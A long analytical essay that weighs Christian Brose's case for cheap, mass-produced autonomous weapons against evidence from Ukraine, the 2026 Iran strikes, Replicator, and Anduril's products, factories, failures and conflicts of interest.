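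Brose repeated the comparison to a House committee in December 2024 and said that America's weapons inventory "is literally missing a zero" (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*). The Pentagon's request for 2024 included only 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles, 118 long-range anti-ship missiles and 125 SM-6 interceptors.

The Tesla comparison is weak. The $37,000 is what a car cost Tesla to make, whereas the $1.35 million is what the government expected to pay for a missile, including the contractor's profit. Tesla also spreads the cost of its factories and engineering over hundreds of thousands of cars a year. Unlike a car, a JASSM-ER needs a heavy warhead, a shape that is hard for radar to detect, and the ability to work the first time after years in storage. Brose is right that larger orders would make missiles cheaper, but the comparison doesn't show how much cheaper.

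He makes a better argument about design. He told the committee that no amount of new manufacturing software would make a Tomahawk easy to mass-produce, because its designers never intended it to be. He said Anduril was making one missile's fuel tank with a casting process used for large toys.

People who don't sell weapons share much of Brose's diagnosis. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2025) also blames the weakening deterrence of China on production rather than on a failure to innovate. But its most urgent priorities include submarines, which are among the most complex and expensive weapons, as well as munitions and drones.

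### What a hit costs

Brose wants the Pentagon to compare weapons by the total cost of threatening a target, since some missiles miss and defenders shoot down others. A simple measure is the cost per hit, which is the price of a missile divided by its chance of hitting. That chance is the probability that it survives the defences multiplied by the probability that it then hits its target. A missile that costs a tenth as much as its rival is therefore the better buy if it hits more than a tenth as often.

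The Tomahawk price used below, $3.6 million per missile, comes from CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury*. All other inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

| | Tomahawk | Cheap missile |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $3.6 million | $360,000 |
| Chance of surviving the defences | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of then hitting | 90% | 50% |
| Overall chance of hitting | 81% | 20% |
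| Cost per hit | $4.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Hits needed to destroy the target | 1 | 4 |
| Cost per destroyed target | $4.4 million | $7.2 million |

The cheap missile costs far less per hit but more per destroyed target, because its smaller warhead has to hit four times. A large enough attack could reverse that result by exhausting the defenders' interceptors. If 80 per cent of the cheap missiles then survived, the cost per destroyed target would fall to $3.6 million.

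Range can matter even more. A Tomahawk flies about 1,000 miles, according to Navy Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (2026), so the ship that fires it can stay far from the enemy. Suppose the cheap missile has a much shorter range, which adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $2 billion destroyer at each launch. Destroying the target takes 20 launches on average, so the added expected loss is $40 million. Launching from trucks or unmanned boats would avoid much of this cost. Brose told the House committee that the Pacific needs autonomous weapons that are much larger and longer-ranged than the small drones used in Ukraine. But longer range and bigger warheads also raise the price.

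Replacing weapons every few years is expensive too. If a missile costs $300,000 and the military replaces it every four years, the military spends $1.5 million over 20 years, more than the cost of one JASSM-ER kept in storage for the same period. In return, it gets newer missiles and a factory that is already running when war begins.

### Did Ukraine prove the case?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks people have exaggerated how much new technology changed the war in Ukraine. In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, he argued that both armies had adapted to new weapons and found countermeasures, so the results looked much like those of earlier wars. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) accepts that the American military must keep adapting, but thinks the war is weaker evidence that the military needs transforming than many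 people assume.

Brose replied in *Moneyball Military* that if Biddle's side must go back to the First World War for comparisons, the future will be far more disturbing than anything American planners have recently experienced. This is a good answer to complacent planners, but it doesn't rebut Biddle, who was comparing Ukraine with the long history of major wars. A war like the First World War would need enormous quantities of ordinary artillery shells, so the comparison supports Brose's argument for volume more than his argument for autonomy.

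The two men agree more than this exchange suggests. Brose calls much of the war "a familiar contest of blood and iron", says tanks and aircraft are not obsolete, and accepts that even revolutionary technologies arrive through gradual adaptation. He cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing as many as 10,000 drones a month, which shows how many drones a modern army needs but also how well countermeasures work.

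Brose overreaches when he credits new technology with helping Ukraine destroy "more than half" of Russia's combat power in 18 months. The headline of the news report he cites reads "nearly half", and artillery, mines and Russian incompetence were also major causes of the losses. Events since 2023 have supported his case better. By 2025, drones were causing most casualties at the front, according to most estimates. But the front still moved slowly, much as Biddle would have expected.

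### The missiles fired at Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. In June, Brose said that "we shot eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks" (Stassis, 2026, *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper*).

The Navy fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first four weeks. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis by Cancian and Park, calculates that the United States had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, so 850 was almost ten years of purchases. But the analysis puts recent production at a little under 200 a year, so 850 was more than four years of production. Brose's figure is therefore right for purchases but roughly double the correct figure for recent production.

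American forces had fired more than 1,000 of these weapons by the ceasefire, after 39 days of fighting. TWZ's *Severity of America's depleted advanced weapons stockpiles detailed in new report* puts the pre-war stock at 3,100, so they had used about a third of it. Cancian and Park expect replacing them to take until late 2030. The Navy asked for 785 more in its 2027 budget, but the first of those will not arrive until March 2030.

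American forces also fired more than 1,100 missiles of the JASSM family, but Cancian and Park expect those stocks to recover much sooner, within about a year, because the Air Force had bought nearly 500 annually for a decade and the production line was already running at full speed. This complicates Brose's argument, since he had used the JASSM-ER as his main example of a weapon that industry cannot make in quantity. It suggests that steady orders can matter as much as simple design, though steady orders are a large part of what he is asking for.

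Brose explained the heavy use of Tomahawks by saying that if a Tomahawk is all you have, you will use it. But the Americans had plenty of other weapons. They hit more than 12,000 targets, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, so other weapons must have hit most of them. These included LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that Forecast International's *War with Iran Puts Pressure on Munitions Inventories and Signals Future Demand* (2026) describes as a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. Cancian and Park warn, however, that the alternatives for hitting ground targets have shorter ranges and put the ships and aircraft that launch them at greater risk.

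CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded that the United States had enough missiles to continue the campaign under any plausible scenario, but that the shortage posed a danger in a later war, such as one with China. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts believe neither cheap munitions nor new weapons deals will fix the problem immediately. Congress's auditors found in November that no single Pentagon office was responsible for the fix, according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026).

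### What Replicator delivered

The closest thing to a trial of Brose's plan was Replicator, which Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. She promised to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the summer of 2025 the military had received only hundreds. The project's former director said that thousands more were on contract and still being built, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025).

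In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter put the project's cost at about $1 billion over two years and say it was on schedule when they left office in January 2025 (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). Much of their account is about finding the money. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so officials had to take funds from other programmes that were spending slowly. The officials still gave contracts to more than 30 hardware and software companies, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

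The budget trouble supports Brose, who complained in 2023 that a few hundred million dollars a year was too little. Other problems had less to do with PPBE. Responsible Statecraft, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes drones that were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and some that were unfinished or only a concept when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find the software one person would need to direct large numbers of different drones. Brose's rule that companies must compete with working products would probably have excluded the unfinished drones, but it would not have produced that software.

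Range was another difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) questions whether the chosen systems, several of them Anduril's, could fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific. Replicator failed to deliver thousands of drones on time, and the drones that did arrive may therefore suit Ukraine better than Taiwan.

### Which of Brose's proposals the government adopted

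Washington has since adopted much of what Brose wanted. In July 2025 Hegseth rescinded policies that he said hindered drone production. That month, Congress also passed a large package of extra spending that doubled DIU's flexible funding to $2 billion. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the package also put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought. In August the Pentagon abolished its central process for approving joint requirements, and in November Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of how it buys weapons. The Cipher Brief noted that the overhaul promised shorter lead times but raised hard questions about safety and industry's incentives.

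Replicator passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. DAWG's original budget for 2026 was $225.9 million. For 2027 the White House requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). This is the scale Brose had in mind, but about $53 billion of the request depends on Congress passing another special spending bill. DAWG would have up to five years to spend that money, which should discourage it from rushing to buy drones that will soon be out of date. One-time funding is still a poor substitute for the regular purchases Brose wants, because companies have little reason to build factories when further orders are uncertain.

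In May 2026 the Pentagon announced framework agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) called this a good start but warned against a drone-heavy strategy. Three months later the Pentagon awarded Raytheon a $22.9 billion deal to produce Tomahawks, according to The National's *US awards Raytheon $22.9bn Tomahawk production deal* (2026). Brose does not object to such purchases in principle, since he said in June that the government should not stop buying exquisite weapons.

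Letting combatant commands buy their own weapons would take the most power from the armed services, and it is the least complete of the changes. DAWG gives one of these commands, Special Operations Command, a large role in buying weapons, but that is still some way from letting the Pacific command buy its own.

### Would Congress let go of the old weapons?

The book's silence on how to change Congress's incentives was, for Hammes, a fatal gap, without which "no solution can succeed".

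In 2023, Brose proposed building support for new weapons before retiring old ones. The Pentagon usually asks Congress to retire a weapon now in exchange for a replacement many years away, and he thinks members are sensible to refuse. He would start by buying small numbers of new weapons while keeping the old. As the new ones improved, commanders would ask for more of them, companies would want to build them, and states would want the jobs. These groups could eventually have more influence than the people who lose when an older weapon is retired.

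This is a realistic account of how Congress works, but it leaves the incentives unchanged and tries to use them to support different weapons. A state that wins a drone factory will defend it just as other states defend shipyards, even if a better drone from elsewhere wins the next competition. Brose's production plans make the politics even harder. In his 2024 testimony, he acknowledged the political benefit of spreading work around the country but argued for putting as much of it as possible under one roof, which would leave most states without a factory to defend.

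Congress has not yet had to choose between old weapons and new ones, because the extra money in 2025 paid for the new ones without cuts to the old. Brose's plan will be harder to carry out when the budget stops growing and Congress has to give up old weapons to buy new ones.

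## Anduril's products and record measured against the argument

Brose's plan works only if companies can build good autonomous weapons cheaply and in large numbers. Anduril is the natural test of this, since Brose helps decide what it makes. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril with four colleagues in 2017.

### What Lattice does

Lattice is Anduril's software for combining sensor data and directing many autonomous systems, and most of the company's products run on it. Suppose it is helping to guard a base against drones. A radar detects something moving, a camera turns toward it, and a radio receiver picks up a control signal from the same direction. Software near each sensor reduces the raw data to a short description of the object's position, speed and likely type. Lattice compares these descriptions, and if they match closely enough it merges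 them into a single track, which it shares with the other machines on the network.

An operator sees the track on a map and sets a task, such as identifying the object or stopping it. The software finds a machine that is close enough and has the right equipment, plans its route, and reassigns the task if that machine fails. These are the steps of Brose's kill chain, and automating the work between them would let one person command many machines.

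### How software is supposed to change hardware

Brose also claims that good software allows simpler hardware. His first example is air defence. He told the House committee in 2024 that armed forces have few trained people to watch radar screens, so they buy a few sophisticated long-range sensors. If software watches the screens instead, they can buy many cheaper sensors and get better coverage.

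Physics partly supports Brose's argument. A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes about 16 times as much power, other things being equal, but only quadruples the area covered. The same power split among 16 small radars could cover 16 times the original area. Small radars could also cover the ground behind hills and detect low-flying missiles still below a distant radar's horizon. But they give little early warning of a ballistic missile, and each site needs electricity, a data link and protection. Brose's argument is therefore much stronger for drones and cruise missiles than for ballistic missiles, the most dangerous weapons China could fire at a base.

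His second example is Dive, Anduril's family of unmanned submarines. A conventional submarine has a large sealed hull that must resist the pressure of the sea. Dive lets water into most of its hull, so the pressure is the same on both sides, and seals only the computer, navigation equipment and other core parts in small compartments. The wall thickness a pressure vessel needs is roughly proportional to its diameter, so a compartment 30 centimetres across needs walls about a tenth as thick as those of a hull three metres across. Because the outer hull doesn't have to resist the sea's pressure, Anduril can 3D-print it from composite material and change its size for a new payload. However, any payload must itself withstand the water, and the submarine has to move the water inside it whenever it speeds up or turns.

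These are sensible designs, but Brose gives Lattice too much of the credit. Dive came from Dive Technologies, a small company that was already developing a submarine with a flooded, 3D-printed hull when Anduril bought it in 2022. Anduril's combat aircraft, Fury, began at Blue Force Technologies, which Anduril bought in 2023. Removing the crew made most of the simplifications possible. Software has to do the crew's work instead, but a competitor's software could also do this.

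Brose also told the committee that nearly 90 per cent of Anduril's products can be made with commercially available components and materials. He was describing what is possible for most of the product range, not the share of commercial parts in each weapon. Commercial supply chains are larger than military ones, but many run through China, which could cut them off in the war these weapons are for.

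### The Barracuda missile

Luckey wants missiles that car factories can make and aircraft that tractor factories can make, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*. The Barracuda cruise missile is Anduril's main attempt at this. The company formed the body of the Air Force's test version with the kind of heated press used to make fibreglass bathtubs. Anduril says a Barracuda needs half as many parts as competing missiles and workers can assemble it with fewer than ten common tools.

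Taiwan's state weapons developer said in September 2025 that it aimed to build the Barracuda-500 for about $216,000, which is the best public figure for the missile's price. The table shows how many Barracuda-500s $10.8 million would buy at that price, and how many it would buy of each of the two American missiles whose costs Brose criticises.

| | Barracuda-500 | JASSM-ER | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
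| Price | $216,000 (target, 2025) | $1.35 million (2022) | $3.6 million |
| Range | Over 575 miles | Over 575 miles | About 1,000 miles |
| Warhead | About 100 lb | 1,000 lb | 1,000 lb |
| Missiles for $10.8 million | 50 | 8 | 3 |
| Total warhead weight | 5,000 lb | 8,000 lb | 3,000 lb |

The Barracuda is the best of the three for overwhelming defences, because the enemy would have to stop 50 missiles instead of eight or three. It is also well suited to fragile targets such as radars and parked aircraft. But the JASSM-ER delivers more explosive for the money, and a large ship or a concrete bunker may need one big warhead. The Taiwanese price is a goal for local production, and the price in American contracts could be quite different.

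In May 2026, the Pentagon announced its framework agreements for 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, and Military Times reported that the US Army would receive thousands of Barracuda-500Ms. This is a big step towards the volume Brose wants. Still, a supply agreement is worth less to a manufacturer than money Congress has already approved, and armed services often cut planned purchases.

Foreign buyers are interested too. Anduril is discussing production of the Barracuda-500 in Poland, according to Reuters' *US arms firm Anduril could make interceptors in Europe, executive says* (2026). In October, Anduril announced Steelfin, a family of cheaper missiles for shooting down incoming weapons, which it describes as a complement to Patriot. Steelfin could ease the shortage of interceptors, but its flight tests will not begin until 2027.

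### The combat aircraft and the submarine

Fury, which the Air Force calls the YFQ-44A, is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. Anduril gave it a commercial engine, simpler landing gear than a normal fighter's, and ordinary mechanical fasteners in place of complex bonding. Brose compares assembling it to putting together shop-bought furniture.

The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics in April 2024 to build competing prototypes. Anduril's Fury first flew on 31 October 2025, about two months after its rival. Anduril said the delay was partly because it wanted the aircraft to fly semi-autonomously from its first flight, without someone steering it remotely. The Air Force planned to decide on production in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Officials had talked of buying 100 to 150 aircraft of the first type and perhaps 1,000 in all.

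Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who started the programme, wanted each aircraft to cost at most about a third as much as an F-35, or under $30 million. That is still more than 100 times the target price of a Barracuda. A commander could accept losing a few such aircraft but could not use them up like ammunition. Fury therefore fits Clark's idea of fewer, better machines more closely than Brose's call for very large numbers of cheap ones.

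Anduril's best result so far may be Ghost Shark, a large submarine in the Dive family. Australia and Anduril shared the cost of developing three prototypes, and the first was ready a year early. In September 2025 Australia agreed to spend A$1.7 billion over five years on a fleet of dozens. This is close to the process Brose recommends, because the company risked its own money and the government bought in quantity after seeing a working product. The fleet is still far smaller than the "few thousand" large unmanned ships and submarines he told Congress the United States and its allies should seek to build.

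### The Ohio factory

Anduril calls its factory near Columbus, Ohio, Arsenal-1. Most weapons factories have equipment for one product, and that equipment sits idle or has to be replaced when orders change. Anduril wants to use the same tools and software for as many products as possible, and to redesign weapons that need special equipment. Workers could then move from drones to missiles if a war made missiles more urgent.

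In 2024 Brose said that at full production Arsenal-1 would employ more than 1,500 people in up to 5 million square feet and could make tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year. Stassis reports that by June 2026 the factory was open and making munitions. Brose cited it as proof that Anduril could meet the military's needs, but he gave no figure for how many weapons it had made. The open factory is evidence that Anduril can raise money and build quickly, but not yet that it can make complicated weapons by the tens of thousands.

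Demand may be as large a problem as production. Even if Anduril won the orders for all 10,000 missiles in the Pentagon's plan, they would amount to less than a year of the output Brose described, though that output also includes smaller and simpler products. If the factory ran well below capacity, its fixed costs would be spread over fewer weapons, and each would cost more.

### Failures and delays

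In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported several failures involving Anduril's products. During a Navy test off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's software stopped working, and sailors warned that people could have died. A mechanical problem damaged Fury's engine in a ground test that summer. In August, a test of Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

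The newspaper also reported that soldiers in Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had trouble with Altius, an Anduril drone that can circle before diving onto a target. The drones crashed or missed, and the SBU stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development and are not signs of fundamental flaws in its technology.

That reply is fair for some of these events. A company that tests early and often will have more accidents than one that tests rarely, and Brose has argued for years that the Pentagon is too afraid of failure. Ground tests are supposed to find problems like the damaged engine on a prototype. The drone boat failures are more worrying because so many boats failed together, which suggests a danger in using the same software in every machine. Altius is the most serious case because Anduril had already supplied it for combat, and it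 did badly against the kind of enemy Brose expects American forces to face.

Security is another problem. In 2025 the Army hired a team led by Anduril and including Palantir and Microsoft to build a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system. That September an Army technology official called the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo and wrote that the Army could not control who saw which information, monitor what users were doing, or confirm that the software was secure. Anduril called this an outdated picture of the project, and the Army said it was dealing with the weaknesses.

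Defense News reported on 13 October 2026 that Anduril had won a contract to expand the system, which suggests that the Army was satisfied with the progress. It is much better to find such flaws in a prototype than in a war, but basic controls on who can see what are difficult to add late. White had criticised Brose's book for neglecting this subject.

In late June 2026 a solid rocket motor exploded during a test at Anduril's site in McHenry, Mississippi. Nobody was hurt, and most of the damage was to the test stand, according to *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026). Matt Grimm, the company's chief operating officer, published photographs and called the explosion a routine part of development. But Anduril confirmed the explosion only after *WIRED* asked, and people inside the company said the motor programme was already behind schedule.

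The delay matters more than the explosion because Brose's plans for Arsenal-1 exclude explosives and propellants, which need separate handling. A fast assembly line in Ohio therefore cannot make up for slow rocket motor production in Mississippi. The Barracuda partly avoids this problem by using a small jet engine for most of its flight, but many interceptors and other missiles depend on solid rocket motors.

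Outsiders may also find it harder to judge whether the products are improving. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons, which makes it harder to know whether systems that use AI will work as promised. Learning quickly from failure works only if buyers hear about the failures. With fewer government testers, buyers will have to rely more on what manufacturers tell them.

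### A factory for submarines

On 6 October 2026, President Trump announced that Anduril would build a shipyard near Baltimore to make parts for the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines, which are among the most exquisite platforms the United States owns. Anduril will invest $3.7 billion and the Navy will bring the total to $6.6 billion (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*). The Navy's share is a maximum (Schuler, 2026, *Anduril to Build Massive Maryland Shipyard for Virginia-Class Submarine Components*).

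The deal is consistent with Brose's military strategy. He told the House committee in 2024 that the United States still needs exquisite systems but that "they alone are insufficient". Submarines were among the most effective American weapons in the CSIS war games, and American shipyards have been building them at a rate well below the Navy's target of two a year. A plan to defend Taiwan would probably include more of them regardless of progress in drones.

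It fits less well with his argument in the same testimony that new manufacturing methods cannot make up for an old design, which he applied to F-35s and destroyers as well as Tomahawks. The Virginia class was designed in the 1990s, and Anduril cannot simplify the submarine's parts as it would those of its own products. Yet the announcement in Seapower's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026) calls the yard "software-defined" and names it Arsenal-2. Brose had used that name in 2024 for a possible second factory for autonomous weapons, perhaps in an allied country.

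Software could still help with scheduling, inspection and training welders, and new capacity would be useful even if the methods were ordinary. If the yard also makes the parts much faster or cheaper, Brose was too pessimistic about old designs. Otherwise, his 2024 argument will look stronger, but his company will have spent a lot of money on the yard.

The ownership of the yard raises a separate problem, because Brose wants the Pentagon to be free to drop a company that loses a competition. Trump said the government would hold about 40 per cent of the yard, as Williams (2026) reports in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*. Dropping a company will be harder when the government owns part of its factory, and Anduril will now have its own reason to want submarine spending to continue.

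### Brose's interest in the remedy

Brose told Clark that he was "a big believer in incentives". He uses them to explain why established contractors like weapons that are hard to make, since the difficulty keeps competitors out and the government pays the extra costs. By the same reasoning, Brose, as an Anduril executive, has an incentive to favour autonomous weapons, private investment in development and frequent competitions for new products, and to notice the evidence that supports them.

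The history of his ideas is a partial answer. The book's main remedy already appears in an essay Brose wrote for *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, which Majalla reprinted as *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. According to a note at the end, he adapted the essay from a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum, in August 2018, before he joined Anduril. He also told Clark that the book grew out of his years in the Senate.

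This makes it unlikely that Anduril's money gave him the idea, and more likely that he joined the company because he already believed it. But he was Anduril's head of strategy when the essay appeared, so the published text does not establish everything he thought in August 2018. The chronology also doesn't show whether he would change his mind in public if the evidence turned against Anduril's products. His concessions since then, such as accepting that the government should keep buying exquisite weapons, have done the company little harm.

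Brose's emphasis has also moved towards things Anduril sells. In the 2019 essay he wrote a good deal about satellites, quantum sensors and war in space. By 2024 he was concentrating on larger autonomous vehicles, cheap missiles and a factory that could make all of them. Ukraine's enormous use of weapons gave him a good independent reason for this change, and researchers with no stake in Anduril have reached similar conclusions about production. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his evidence carefully, especially on cost and manufacturing, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

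Luckey's position is more delicate because he now advises the Pentagon, which is Anduril's customer. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth named him, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). Their findings are due by 28 January 2027 and should identify weapons the military will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). The study does not award contracts, but it could influence which ones the Pentagon creates.

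The submarine announcement came six days later. Stanciuc's *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's response to the timing: "There's really nothing to see here." The timing is weak evidence of favouritism, because a deal of this size probably took months to negotiate. The study's recommendations are a greater concern. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) points out that Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could benefit from the study's advice on autonomous weapons. Competitors and Congress should be able to challenge the main report, which will be public, but they will have much less opportunity to challenge its classified annex, where the most specific recommendations may appear.

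### Would open interfaces prevent dependence on Lattice?

Luckey wants every sensor to be able to send data to every weapon, including those of allies. Connecting each pair separately could take 600 connections for 30 types of sensor and 20 types of weapon. With a common interface, 50 would be enough. This is a strong argument for something like Lattice, but whoever controls the common interface would have a lot of power.

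Brose answers that Lattice allows a "fully open architecture", in which Anduril can replace a sensor, radio or computer without disturbing the rest of a machine. This helps the Pentagon avoid depending on the companies that make these parts, but it does not by itself help the Pentagon replace Lattice. Other companies may have written their software to work with Lattice, soldiers may have trained on it, and Anduril may hold the test data that a competitor would need to match Lattice's performance.

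Brose's favourite example from business is Tesla, which he admires for writing its cars' software as one integrated product. He quotes the head of Ford complaining that code from 150 suppliers does not work together. Tesla's approach works for a carmaker because a dissatisfied customer can buy another car, but an army that has connected its sensors and weapons through one company's software cannot switch suppliers so easily.

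The Air Force has a better safeguard for its unmanned combat aircraft. It owns the standard that connects the mission-flying software to the rest of the aircraft, and it chose Shield AI, an Anduril competitor, to supply that software for Anduril's Fury. The Pentagon can therefore compare two companies' software in the same aircraft and replace one if it performs poorly. Anduril deserves some credit for building an aircraft that can run a rival's software.

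Doing the same for a whole battle network would be harder. In March 2026 the Army announced an agreement with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion over as long as ten years, that combined more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements. This should reduce paperwork and make products easier to connect, but it also makes Anduril the easy choice whenever the Army needs something new. To keep a real alternative, the Army would have to own the interfaces and data, and pay to run a competitor's software in regular exercises even when Lattice was working well.

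European governments are already asking who will control later changes to the software in weapons they buy. Brian Moran, who runs Anduril's European business, told Reuters that "sovereignty has a cost" in money and time. He is right, but relying on a supplier also has a cost, and a buyer may not know how high it is until the contract comes up for renewal.
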